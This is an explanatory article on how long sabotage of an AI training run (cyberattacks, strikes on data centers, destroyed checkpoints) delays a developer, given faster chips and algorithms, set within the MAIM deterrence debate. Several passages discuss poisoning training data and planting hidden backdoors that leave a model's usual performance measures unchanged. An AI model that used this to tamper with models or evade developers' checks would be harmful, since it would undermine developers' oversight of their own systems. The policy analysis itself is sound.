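# How long sabotage of an AI training run delays a rival when chips and algorithms keep improving

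## Nominal downtime and effective delay

Developers produce large AI models in training runs, which are continuous computing jobs that use many chips and can last for months. A state that wanted to slow a foreign developer could sabotage a run, for instance with a cyberattack or by bombing the building that houses the chips. How much this would delay the developer in reaching its goal is harder to estimate than it looks, because AI chips and training methods improve quickly and a developer that has to start over can use better ones.

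Nominal downtime is the run time whose results a developer loses to sabotage plus the idle time before training restarts. Effective delay is how much later the developer reaches a named capability than it would have without the sabotage. Suppose sabotage destroys the results of a four-month run on its last day, and the developer needs two months before it can train again. The nominal downtime is six months. The effective delay is also six months if the second run takes as long as the first. If better chips and methods cut the second run to three months, a figure chosen only for illustration, the effective delay is five months.

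If the developer reruns the same job, the effective delay equals the nominal downtime minus the time the second run saves over the first, and that saving depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. The effective delay may exceed the nominal downtime if the attack removes computing power that the developer needed for research, because better methods then arrive late.

The question became practical in 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence alone (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would sabotage the rival's project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage the attempt. The possible attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open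 cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers and finally to wider hostilities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe one trigger as a huge fleet of AI systems that develops the next generation of AI on its own. They hope that MAIM can hold off destabilizing development "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify.

These delays matter only if they are long enough, and whether months are enough is disputed. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets the threshold for a successful campaign of attacks at six months of delay. The developer in the example has exactly six months of nominal downtime, which meets that threshold, but its effective delay is shorter and does not.

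### From chips to capability

Four months is an ordinary length for a large run. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model for 54 days on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month run on 9,600. The research group Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because hardware and algorithms improve so fast that a developer planning one would do better to start later. The same improvement makes effective delay differ from nominal downtime.

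An attack may hit only one stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes pretraining, which gives a model its ability to compress the information in text, from the later reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as an assistant. A developer that loses its reinforcement learning but still has the pretrained model does not have to repeat pretraining.

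Developers also do a great deal of work before the run that produces the finished model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of which ideas work, and models that companies train but never release. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas rather than train the final model. A developer that loses its final run keeps what it learned from past experiments, but it may be unable to do new ones if the same chips serve both purposes.

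Comparing training runs before and after sabotage requires a measure that covers both hardware and methods. This measure, effective compute, is the number of training operations multiplied by how efficiently algorithms and data turn them into capability. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, the same chips running for the same time deliver twice the effective compute.

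Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, due to better algorithms and data. At a factor of 3 a year, a capability that needs nine units of compute today will need three in a year and one in two years. Researchers can measure this progress for a capability that some developer has already reached (catch-up progress) or for the most capable models being trained (frontier progress). The two rates can differ. Frontier progress is more relevant for a leading developer whose lost run was meant to reach a capability nobody had yet achieved.

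The growth rate *g* is the continuous yearly rate at which better chips and software together make newly started runs faster. It is the natural logarithm of the yearly speedup, so if a run that starts a year later goes 3 times as fast, *g* is 1.10, and if it goes 10 times as fast, *g* is 2.30.

### What the attack destroys

The four-month example assumes that the developer keeps its chips but loses everything the run had produced. Sabotage could do much less damage than that, or much more.

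| The developer loses | It normally keeps | Nominal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Work since the last sound checkpoint | The rest of the run, the chips, code, data, methods, staff and earlier models | Minutes or hours of work, plus time for repairs |
| Every checkpoint, or its trust in every checkpoint | The chips, code, data, methods, staff and earlier models | The whole run so far, plus time for investigation and repairs |
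| The chips | Code, data, methods, staff and earlier models, and any checkpoint stored elsewhere | The wait for other chips, plus the run so far if no checkpoint survives |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model from which training can resume. It holds the complete state of the training job, which *MoFa* (2025) lists as the model's parameters, the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts those parameters) and the seeds of the random number generators. Developers save checkpoints often because equipment fails often. Meta's 54-day run had 419 unexpected failures, about one every three hours. According to *Checkmate* (2025), with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure in that run meant repeating an average of 4,096 GPU-hours of work, which is 15 minutes for the whole cluster. On a much smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an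 average loss of 0.98 hours over 23 abnormal terminations.

ByteDance's engineers reduced these losses further. Wan and colleagues report that training was productive for up to 97 percent of the three months, which leaves a little under three days for all failures, diagnoses and restarts. An attacker who merely crashes a training job therefore causes damage that the developer already repairs routinely. Causing real downtime takes a more lasting disruption, such as a long power cut. Even then, the developer resumes the old run where it stopped. It has almost no work to redo, so it cannot save much time by redoing that work faster, and the effective delay stays close to the nominal downtime.

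The situation is different when no usable checkpoint remains, which could happen if the attacker deletes or destroys every copy. How hard this is depends partly on how the developer stores checkpoints. The ByteDance system keeps backups in the memory and on the disks of other machines in the same cluster, so it can recover quickly without slow transfers from remote storage. This design relies on machines usually failing one at a time. That is a reasonable assumption for accidents, but an attacker could target many machines at once, and a developer with no further copy at another site could lose the run and its backups together.

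Even if saved copies of the model survive, the developer may no longer trust them. A similar problem already occurs by accident in silent data corruption, when a chip returns wrong results without reporting an error. The machines in a run combine their results at each step, so one bad contribution can spread to the whole model. Wan and colleagues found that the chipmaker Nvidia's own diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of such faults, and in one case they needed more than eight hours of testing to find the faulty machines. If tampering were as hard to find, the developer would have to go back to the last copy it was sure predated the tampering. If the tampering began in the first week, the developer would have to redo nearly the whole run.

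Contaminated training data could have the same effect. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant regardless of the size of the training set. The developer would then also have to doubt its data, which the table lists among the things a developer normally keeps. Delaney adds that an attacker might only need to claim to have planted malicious code, since the claim could stop a state from trusting its own models for sensitive work.

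*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counters that developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the run ended. They could then restart or go back to the last good version. This argument is convincing for tampering that makes the model worse, but less so for a hidden backdoor, which could leave the usual performance measures unchanged.

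A restart is most clearly faster than the original run when the developer still has its chips. Some of the speedup comes from improvements made during the lost run. ByteDance began its three-month run with a simple version of the training code and kept improving it until it used the chips 1.25 times as efficiently as at the start. In a one-month run of a model with a different design, the factor was 1.58. A developer that lost either run would start the next one with the improved code. It would save less time than those factors suggest, because the original run had already benefited from part of the improvement.

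Sabotage is most damaging when the developer loses its chips, and frontier data centers are large fixed targets. Help Net Security puts the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana at the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, drawing an estimated 751 megawatts. On March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes caused regional outages and show that missiles and drones can reach this kind of building, but they don't show how much training time a developer would lose.

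An attack on hardware may also be incomplete. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, and expects attacks on scattered and varied AI hardware to face similar difficulties. A developer with chips elsewhere can move the run to them and resume from a checkpoint if one is stored at another site. But this takes those chips away from other work, possibly experiments.

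### The run, the capability and the lead

People who say that sabotage would "delay a rival" may mean that it would delay the current run, delay the capability that the run was meant to reach, or reduce the rival's lead over someone else.

The delay to the run is the easiest to observe but often the least informative, because the developer may never finish that run. If a better design is ready by the time the chips are working again, the developer will probably train that instead and still reach the capability fairly soon.

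Effective delay is how much later a developer reaches a given level of capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists among its open research questions how long an actor would need to reach a particular level of model capability from different starting points. Answering this requires a way to tell when the developer has reached that level, and the choice of measure can change the result. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text, but Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer that improved its reinforcement learning in the meantime could be five months late by that measure but less than five months late at writing software.

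How much sabotage changes a developer's lead depends on whether its rival is delayed too. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead, and sabotage sets it back by an effective five months. If the rival continues undisturbed, the lead shrinks to two months. If the developer retaliates and delays the rival by five months as well, the lead returns to seven months, and both arrive later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes mutual deterrence as this kind of reciprocal slowdown. Abecassis saw much the same thing in tabletop exercises, though he calls the sample limited. The US and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace.

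Delaney argues that the gap in capabilities is what matters, since reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the US supreme. Gaps between competitors can be about as short as the delays in question. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) 6 to 7 months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities. An effective delay of five months would remove most of a lead that size if the trailing developer kept up its pace.

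## How much time a restarted run wins back

The five-month delay in the example of the four-month run assumed that the second run would take three months. A better estimate requires the rate at which training gets faster and a way to turn that rate into a date. People worked out the mathematics before large AI models existed, for the related decision of whether to start a long job now or wait for better equipment.

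### When waiting pays

In a 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory asked when a researcher with a fixed budget should delay a long calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a form of Moore's law. The paper is partly a joke, and they called waiting "slacking", but the mathematics is sound.

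A job that would take *N* months on today's computer takes *N*·2^(−*s*/18) months on a computer bought *s* months from now. Counting the wait, the researcher has the result after

*s* + *N*·2^(−*s*/18) months.

Waiting longer raises the first term and lowers the second. If the job is short, the second term is already small, so shrinking it cannot make up for the wait. The two effects balance for a job of 18/ln 2 months, or about 26, and any shorter job finishes earliest if the researcher starts immediately. A longer job finishes earliest if the researcher waits until it would take about 26 months and then begins. For example, if a job would take 41.2 months today, waiting a year lets the researcher finish about three months sooner than starting at once.

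In one of their examples, a researcher with a 40-month computing job could spend two years at the beach, buy a new computer and still finish at about the same time as someone who had started immediately. A researcher who computed for those two years and then lost everything, much as in sabotage, could also buy a new computer and finish with almost no delay, because it could do the whole job in about the time the old one needed for the rest.

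Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied this reasoning to starships. A later, faster ship may overtake a crew that leaves early, which gives every crew a reason to wait. Kennedy showed that after some point, waiting longer no longer brings an earlier arrival, even if ships keep getting faster. His example was a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, which would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometers per second. The spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams quotes his estimate that, if speeds double every century, travelers could wait 690 years, make the trip in 100 and arrive 790 years from now. In a comment there, Kennedy added that the calculation could be crucial if several groups race for the same planet, since a group that leaves at the wrong time may arrive last.

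In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) calculated when travelers gain nothing by waiting for a faster ship. If top speed doubles every *h* years, waiting does not bring an earlier arrival once the trip would take *h*/ln 2 years or less. Heller found that vehicle speeds doubled every 15 years from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe, which makes the threshold about 22 years. At that rate, travelers facing a trip that would take 100 years at today's speed would arrive soonest by waiting 33 years and then traveling for 22.

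The thresholds for computers and starships come from the same formula. A quantity that doubles every *h* years grows continuously at a rate *g* = ln 2/*h*, and the longest job worth starting right away lasts 1/*g* years.

### The longest run worth starting

Researchers at Epoch AI brought this argument to AI training. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed budget that wants to do as much training as it can before a deadline *T*. If it buys its chips and starts at time *S*, the run lasts *T* − *S*. Chips bought at *S* deliver computing power per dollar in proportion to exp(*gS*), so the total amount of training is proportional to

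(*T* − *S*)·exp(*gS*).

Starting slightly later gives the run better chips but less time to use them. The gain and the loss cancel when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*. A developer planning a run longer than 1/*g* would get more training done by the deadline if it started later.

The best run length doesn't depend on the assumption of a fixed deadline. A developer that wants a certain capability would usually accept a short slip. If it fixes the capability and tries to reach it as early as possible, it faces the problem that Gottbrath and colleagues solved, and its best run length is also 1/*g*. Sevilla and colleagues defend the deadline differently, arguing that many developers start runs at different times, and that in any given quarter the one that releases the model with the most training compute will be the one whose run was closest to the best length.

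The result depends heavily on which improvements *g* includes. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. With this hardware progress alone, the longest worthwhile run was 3.6 years. Adding software progress reduced the limit to 1.2 years. They estimated software progress from image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed result had fallen 44-fold over seven years, and they thought some kinds of progress were faster.

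If a developer's budget rises every year and it must buy all its chips at the start, it has another reason to wait, and the longest worthwhile run falls to 6.5 months. If it can add chips during the run, it benefits from the growing budget without waiting. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the budget grows and the developer can add chips but must keep the training methods it started with. The longest worthwhile run in that case is 10.2 months.

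The nine-month limit that Epoch AI published in 2025 comes from the same model with newer data. In this version, software progress multiplies effective compute by 3 a year and hardware progress multiplies it by 1.35. Continuous growth rates add, so *g* is 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, and 1/*g* is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. If training sped up tenfold a year, the limit would be 5.2 months.

### The restart formula

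A small change to this model gives the effective delay after sabotage. The formula is this reference's own calculation. Suppose an attacker destroys a run that would have taken a time *L*, and the developer starts again from nothing at a time *x* after the original start. New runs have been getting faster at the rate *g*, so the second run reaches the same capability in *L*·exp(−*gx*). The developer gets there at *x* + *L*·exp(−*gx*), when it would otherwise have got there at *L*. The difference is

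effective delay = *x* − *L*(1 − exp(−*gx*)).

The developer loses everything up to the attack, so *x* is the nominal downtime. The term after the minus sign is the time the developer wins back.

The table applies the formula to a four-month run that an attacker destroys on its last day. In one case the developer is idle for two months, so *x* is 6 months. In the other it is idle for 18 months, perhaps because it has to replace its chips, so *x* is 22 months.

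| Yearly speedup of new runs | Second run after 2 idle months | Effective delay after 2 idle months | Effective delay after 18 idle months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 22.0 months |
| 3× | 2.3 months | 4.3 months | 18.5 months |
| 10× | 1.3 months | 3.3 months | 18.1 months |
| 60× | 0.5 months | 2.5 months | 18.0 months |

With two idle months, a threefold yearly speedup wins back 1.7 of the six months, and a tenfold speedup wins back 2.7. Raising the speedup from tenfold to sixtyfold shortens the delay by less than another month, because the second run is already short.

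The time won back can never exceed *L*, however fast training improves, because progress can at most shrink the second run to nothing. If the attack comes on the last day of the run, the developer is therefore always late by at least the time it spent idle. This matters most for long outages. After 18 idle months, the second run takes about two weeks at 3× a year and less than two days at 10×, but the developer is still about a year and a half late. Better chips and algorithms can make up for much of the damage when an attack destroys only the results of a run, but very little when it keeps the developer from training at all.

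After a short setback, the developer wins back a share of the lost time equal to about *gL*. For a four-month run, this is 37 percent at 3× a year and 77 percent at 10×. A developer that lost the first week of such a run and restarted immediately would finish about four and a half days late at the lower rate and less than two days late at the higher one.

When *gL* equals 1, the run is exactly as long as Epoch's limit, and a small setback causes almost no delay. At that length, the better chips and algorithms available from a slightly later start almost make up for the lost time. At Epoch's rates, a developer that lost the first month of an 8.6-month run would finish less than two days late. A large setback still causes a long delay. If the developer lost the same run on its last day and restarted at once, it would finish 3.2 months late.

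The formula can give a negative delay. At 60× a year, the longest run worth starting is 2.9 months. If a developer had started a four-month run, a setback of less than about two months would make it finish slightly earlier. The developer would have planned badly, and could have gained the same time by choosing to start later.

Many large runs have lasted a little less than four months. Epoch AI's dataset lists 90 days for xAI's Grok 3, 95 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 133 for LG's EXAONE 4.0. When a run is shorter, sabotage can destroy less work, and restarting with better chips and algorithms wins back less time. If an attacker destroyed a three-month run on its last day and the developer then sat idle for two months, the nominal downtime would be five months. The effective delay would be 3.9 months if chips and algorithms together improved 3× a year,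 and 3.1 months if they improved 10×.

### Resuming or starting afresh

A developer with a sound checkpoint can resume the old run instead. Resuming doesn't harm the model if the developer has saved the complete state of the job. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) found that a run with interruptions had exactly the same result as an uninterrupted one. Discarding the optimizer's state at each interruption made the model measurably worse at predicting text.

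Even so, resuming is not always the fastest choice. Suppose the developer had completed a share *c* of the run. Resuming leaves (1 − *c*)*L* still to do with the old methods, while a fresh run with new methods takes *L*·exp(−*gx*). Starting afresh is faster if

*c* < 1 − exp(−*gx*).

If both runs would use the same chips, *g* should include only software progress, because newer hardware gives neither run an advantage. The time *x* also depends on *c*, since a run that got further must have started earlier.

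If a two-month outage interrupts a four-month run and software improves tenfold a year, a developer that had completed less than about 55 percent of the run would reach its goal sooner by restarting than by resuming from the checkpoint. If software improves only threefold a year, the threshold is 24 percent.

Suppose chips and algorithms improve at the tenfold rate and the attack comes one month into the run. The developer would finish two months late if it resumed from the checkpoint and 1.2 months late if it started over. An attacker who also destroyed the checkpoint would gain nothing, because the developer would do better to start over anyway.

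In practice, the break-even point is probably lower, because developers can often add a new method to an old run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek continued training an existing model to add a design that lets a model attend to selected parts of a text instead of all of it.

Marin, a project that develops open-source language models, changed the architecture of its 32-billion-parameter model in the middle of a run. The model's error had been jumping suddenly, and the jumps got worse until the run was no longer usable. By then the team had trained on 2.7 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) of an eventual 6.4 trillion. Clipping the size of updates, rebuilding the optimizer's state and switching to a different optimizer all failed to fix the problem. The team had ruled out starting from scratch, so it moved the partly trained parameters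 into a slightly different architecture, which normalizes some values in the attention layers. The model recovered from the change within about 10 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the training that remained, and the jumps disappeared.

If a developer can add some new methods to the old run, only the rest of the software progress counts in favor of a fresh start. Suppose software improves tenfold a year, but half of that improvement, a factor of about 3.2, carries over to the old run. The break-even point for the four-month run then drops from 55 percent to about 25 percent.

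A fresh start makes more sense when the old run has a flaw that the developer can't repair. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes such a case with SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. About 1 trillion tokens into a planned 11 trillion, the team noticed that the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. A bug had given separate parts of the model matching random starting values. The team expected the finished model to perform about as well as its predecessor but cost almost twice as much to train, so it restarted the run, losing only about a tenth of the planned training. According to the playbook, developers can correct many lesser problems during a run.

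OpenAI tried both approaches on one project, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that the run lasted ten months, during which the game, the code and the model's design kept changing. The team adapted the partly trained model to these changes more than twenty times, a procedure it called surgery, instead of starting over after each one. The paper's rough estimate is that restarting after each major change would have stretched the project to 40 months.

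The team then trained a second system from scratch, using only the final version of everything. Training took two months and about 20 percent of the original's compute, and the new system won more than 98 percent of its games against the original, which had stopped improving at a lower level of skill. So a run that a developer has patched many times may level off below what a fresh run could reach. The break-even calculation leaves out this reason to start afresh.

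The second Dota run is also a natural experiment in restarting. If an attacker had destroyed every copy of the first system on its last day, and OpenAI had started the second run at once, the nominal downtime would have been ten months and the effective delay at most about two months. Few AI developers could expect to recover that well. Much of the time saved came from skipping detours, such as training on old versions of the game, and a developer that settles its methods before a run begins has fewer to skip. Berner and colleagues also point out that they could not have trained the second system without the lessons of the first, and they would have learned few of those lessons if an attack had come in the first weeks.

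### How far the assumptions hold

The formula treats progress as smooth, but real progress is uneven. New generations of chips arrive every year or two, and a single change in training methods can matter more than a year of small ones. Heller notes that vehicle speeds made similar jumps whenever a new technology came in. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found an abrupt change in OpenAI's data on how well its base models predict text. The models' measured error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. These data don't measure *g* directly, but they suggest that a rate estimated from the years before 2026 could be badly out of date.

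Epoch AI doesn't expect uneven progress to change its conclusions about run length much. Uneven progress can matter more for a restart, but it is easy to account for. If training becomes *F* times faster between the two starting dates, the effective delay is *x* − *L*(1 − 1/*F*), regardless of how progress was spread over that time.

In the six-month case, steady progress of 3× a year makes training 1.7 times as fast after six months, and the delay is 4.3 months. If nothing improves in those months, the delay is six months. If a threefold improvement arrives all at once, the delay is 3.3 months. When these two outcomes are equally likely, the average delay is 4.7 months, slightly more than under steady progress, because the time saved doesn't grow in proportion to the speedup: the second run can't take less than zero time.

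The formula also assumes that developers don't change their methods during a run. The Marin and Dota runs are clear exceptions, and smaller changes are routine. According to Hugging Face, developers used to keep one mixture of training data for a whole run, but many now change it along the way. Epoch AI thinks developers can also add newly bought chips mid-run, with some engineering effort. A restart saves less time when the original run would have sped up too, as with ByteDance's training code.

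It is possible to calculate how large this effect could be. Suppose a developer could apply every improvement immediately to a run in progress. All runs would then go equally fast on any given date, and the second run would take

ln(1 + exp(−*gx*)·(exp(*gL*) − 1))/*g*.

In the six-month case, the effective delay would be 4.5 months instead of 4.3 at 3× a year, and 3.6 months instead of 3.3 at 10×. The true delay is somewhere between the two figures in each pair, so this assumption makes little difference.

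The assumption of a fixed target matters more, because the formula compares the dates on which a developer reaches the same capability, and after a restart the developer may prefer to aim higher. If progress is 3× a year, the developer could stop the second run after 2.3 months with a model as good as the one it lost, or train for the full four months and get a model with 1.7 times the effective compute. With the longer run, its next model would appear six months late, and an outside observer could easily conclude that progress had saved no time.

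The developer could also use more chips for the second run than for the first. This would shorten the run even if chips and algorithms had not improved, and the formula leaves it out. The speedup can be smaller than the increase in chips. Berner and colleagues found that, early in training, processing eight times as much data at each step, which takes correspondingly more machines, let their system learn only about 2.5 times as fast.

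A further assumption is that methods keep improving while the developer can't train. That is plausible if researchers can still work and run experiments. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a concern at Anthropic that, under proposed limits on pretraining, AI companies could use the time to find better ways to train. A developer that still had its compute for experiments after sabotage would have the same opportunity. If the attack took that compute away, *g* would fall and the delay would grow.

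In 2023, students in a mentorship program with Epoch researchers compared Epoch's model with data on 95 training runs to see whether developers behave as it implies. The longest run had lasted six months, which was within every limit they considered except the shortest, 5.4 months. That limit assumed rising budgets that a developer had to spend at the start.

But the students found no sign that developers had chosen the length of their runs as the model describes. If developers had weighed longer runs against better chips, the longer runs in any given year should have used less cost-efficient hardware. This pattern appeared only in 2016, a year with four runs. The average run used a type of chip that was two and a half years old and gave roughly half the computing power per dollar of the best available. The same was true of the largest and longest runs. People at the research group EleutherAI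 told the students that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict to plan around. The students concluded with more than 95 percent confidence that the model did not describe past decisions, although they still found its upper limits plausible.

Epoch conceded part of this in its reply, saying that developers seem mostly to weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. It still considered the argument a convincing upper bound as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving as fast as they have.

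The restart formula takes the length of the lost run as given and gives only how much faster the developer could do the same work later, so it applies even if developers don't choose the best run length. The students' finding does affect the claim that a small setback causes almost no delay, because that claim holds only for runs near Epoch's limit. A 95-day run like GPT-4's is well short of that limit. At Epoch's rates, its *gL* is 0.36, so nearly two-thirds of a small setback would remain as effective delay.

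The age of the chips also affects *g*. If developers often train on hardware more than two years old, a developer that still has its chips after an attack will probably restart on the same ones. Newer hardware would then save it no time, so *g* should include only software progress.

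## What newer chips contribute to a restart

Published growth rates for AI hardware range from about 1.5 to more than 4 times a year. They differ because researchers measure three things: how much computing power a dollar buys, how much one developer has, and how much exists in the world. Only computing power per dollar belongs in *g*, and only if the developer has to buy new chips.

### Three growth rates

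Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by an average of 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. For each quarter, it divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold, across 24 types, by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. The nine-month limit on run length was based on 35 percent annual growth, and using 49 percent instead lowers it from 8.6 months to 8.0. The estimate relies on manufacturers' specifications, and chips don't reach the specified performance in real training. It also values Google's and Amazon's own chips at close to what they cost to make, so they look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

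The best data for a single developer come from OpenAI, the only leading one to disclose its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. By this estimate, OpenAI went from 103,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million in two years, roughly quadrupling each year. The 90 percent interval for the last figure is 1.25 to 2.19 million. Most of this growth came from added power capacity, which tripled each year, and the rest came from more efficient chips.

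According to more recent data in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending doesn't translate directly into computing power, partly because GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's total AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, but 12 to 16 million were probably running, depending on how long installation takes. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

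| What grows | Latest estimate | What it affects after sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of new chips | 1.49× a year from 2023 to 2025 | The speed of a second run if the developer spends the same money on replacement chips |
| One developer's capacity | About 4× a year at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 | How many chips the developer would have had by a given date without the attack |
| The world's capacity | About 3× in 2025 | How many chips exist for the developer to buy or rent |

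### When the chips survive

A developer that restarts on its surviving chips gains nothing from newer hardware, and it may keep those chips for years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, so it keeps the same chips as its fleet grows.

Using the wrong rate can noticeably distort the estimated delay. If an attacker destroys the four-month run on its last day, two idle months follow, and software improves threefold a year, the effective delay is 4.3 months. Adding the 49 percent yearly improvement in chips would lower the estimate to 3.9 months, and adding OpenAI's fourfold growth in capacity instead would lower it to 3.2.

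Old chips can become faster because engineers keep improving the software that runs on them. In June 2026, Nvidia reported that its GB300 chips trained the DeepSeek-V3 model 1.3 times as fast as three months earlier, with no change to the hardware. A developer whose chips survived could use such an improvement in its second run, but it could often have added the improvement to the original run too, as ByteDance did with its training code. DeepSeek-V3 was new to the benchmark Nvidia was tuning for, so the next three months would probably bring a smaller speedup.

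The developer may also receive chips that it ordered before the attack, and the second run can use them. These chips are not clearly a benefit of starting later, because they would have arrived anyway and the original run might have used them too.

In the run-length model by Sevilla and colleagues, the longest worthwhile run is 3.6 years when only hardware improves. Rising budgets cut this to 9.1 months if the developer must buy all its chips at the start, but don't shorten it if the developer can add chips along the way.

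Suppose a run would take four months on a developer's current cluster, and a delivery doubles the cluster after two months. If the developer can add the new chips to the run, it finishes after three months. Now suppose an attacker destroys the run just as the chips arrive, and the developer restarts at once on the larger cluster. The second run takes two months, so the developer finishes four months after the original start. That matches the original four-month schedule, but the attack still delayed the developer by a month, because without it the run would have finished after three.

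If a developer loses two months of work on a small cluster and can repeat it in one month on a larger cluster, it wins back one of the two months it lost. If it had kept a checkpoint, it could have resumed on the larger cluster and finished on time. If it had meant the new chips for another project, using them to repeat the lost run would delay that project instead.

### When the developer has to replace its chips

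If the attack destroys the chips, the developer benefits from newer hardware only if it can get some. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes roughly half a year. A shortage could make the wait much longer.

Renting can be quicker. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's data show that nearly all of that capacity was in place by November 2025. A developer that rents a site like this after an attack spends less time idle, but it may get chips no better than the ones it lost.

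The world has far more chips than any one developer would need to replace. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20 to 30 percent of the capacity running at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. But Google builds TPUs mainly for its own work and its cloud customers, so a developer that needed them urgently would have to outbid or displace someone else.

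The gain from replacement chips also depends on timing, because chips improve in generations. Average performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. A dollar spent on H100s bought almost the same performance in the third quarter of 2024 as in the first. In the fourth quarter, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, bought 1.9 times as much. A developer that lost its H100s early in 2024 would have gained almost nothing from newer Nvidia chips if it replaced them in September, but a few months later it could have bought nearly twice the computing power for the same money.

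The next generation, Vera Rubin, arrived just as abruptly. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin brought in $20 billion the following quarter. That was about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue, so a developer buying replacements that autumn could easily have ended up with the older generation.

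### A restart from Hopper to Blackwell

The step from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell shows how newer chips can shorten a delay. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy. In November 2025, Nvidia reported that 2,560 Blackwell chips had reached the target for Llama 3.1 405B in 18.79 minutes, three times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips. The test covers only a tiny part of a full training run, but it compares the chips' speed directly.

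Suppose a developer loses its Hopper chips and a four-month training run on the run's last day, and training methods don't improve. If it gets the same number of Hopper chips after three months, the second run takes another four, and the effective delay is seven months. If it gets Blackwell chips after five months, the second run takes 1.3 months, and the effective delay is 6.3 months, which is shorter despite the longer wait for chips.

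This advantage shrinks if the developer has only enough money to replace what it lost, since each Blackwell chip costs more. At 1.9 times the performance per dollar, the second run would take 2.1 months and the delay would be 7.1 months, about the same as with Hopper. This probably overstates the delay, because Epoch AI's measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each value, so a chip that works twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones scores the same on both. Blackwell chips have this speedup, and Nvidia used it in the benchmark. With the same budget, the delay is probably between 6.3 and 7.1 months.

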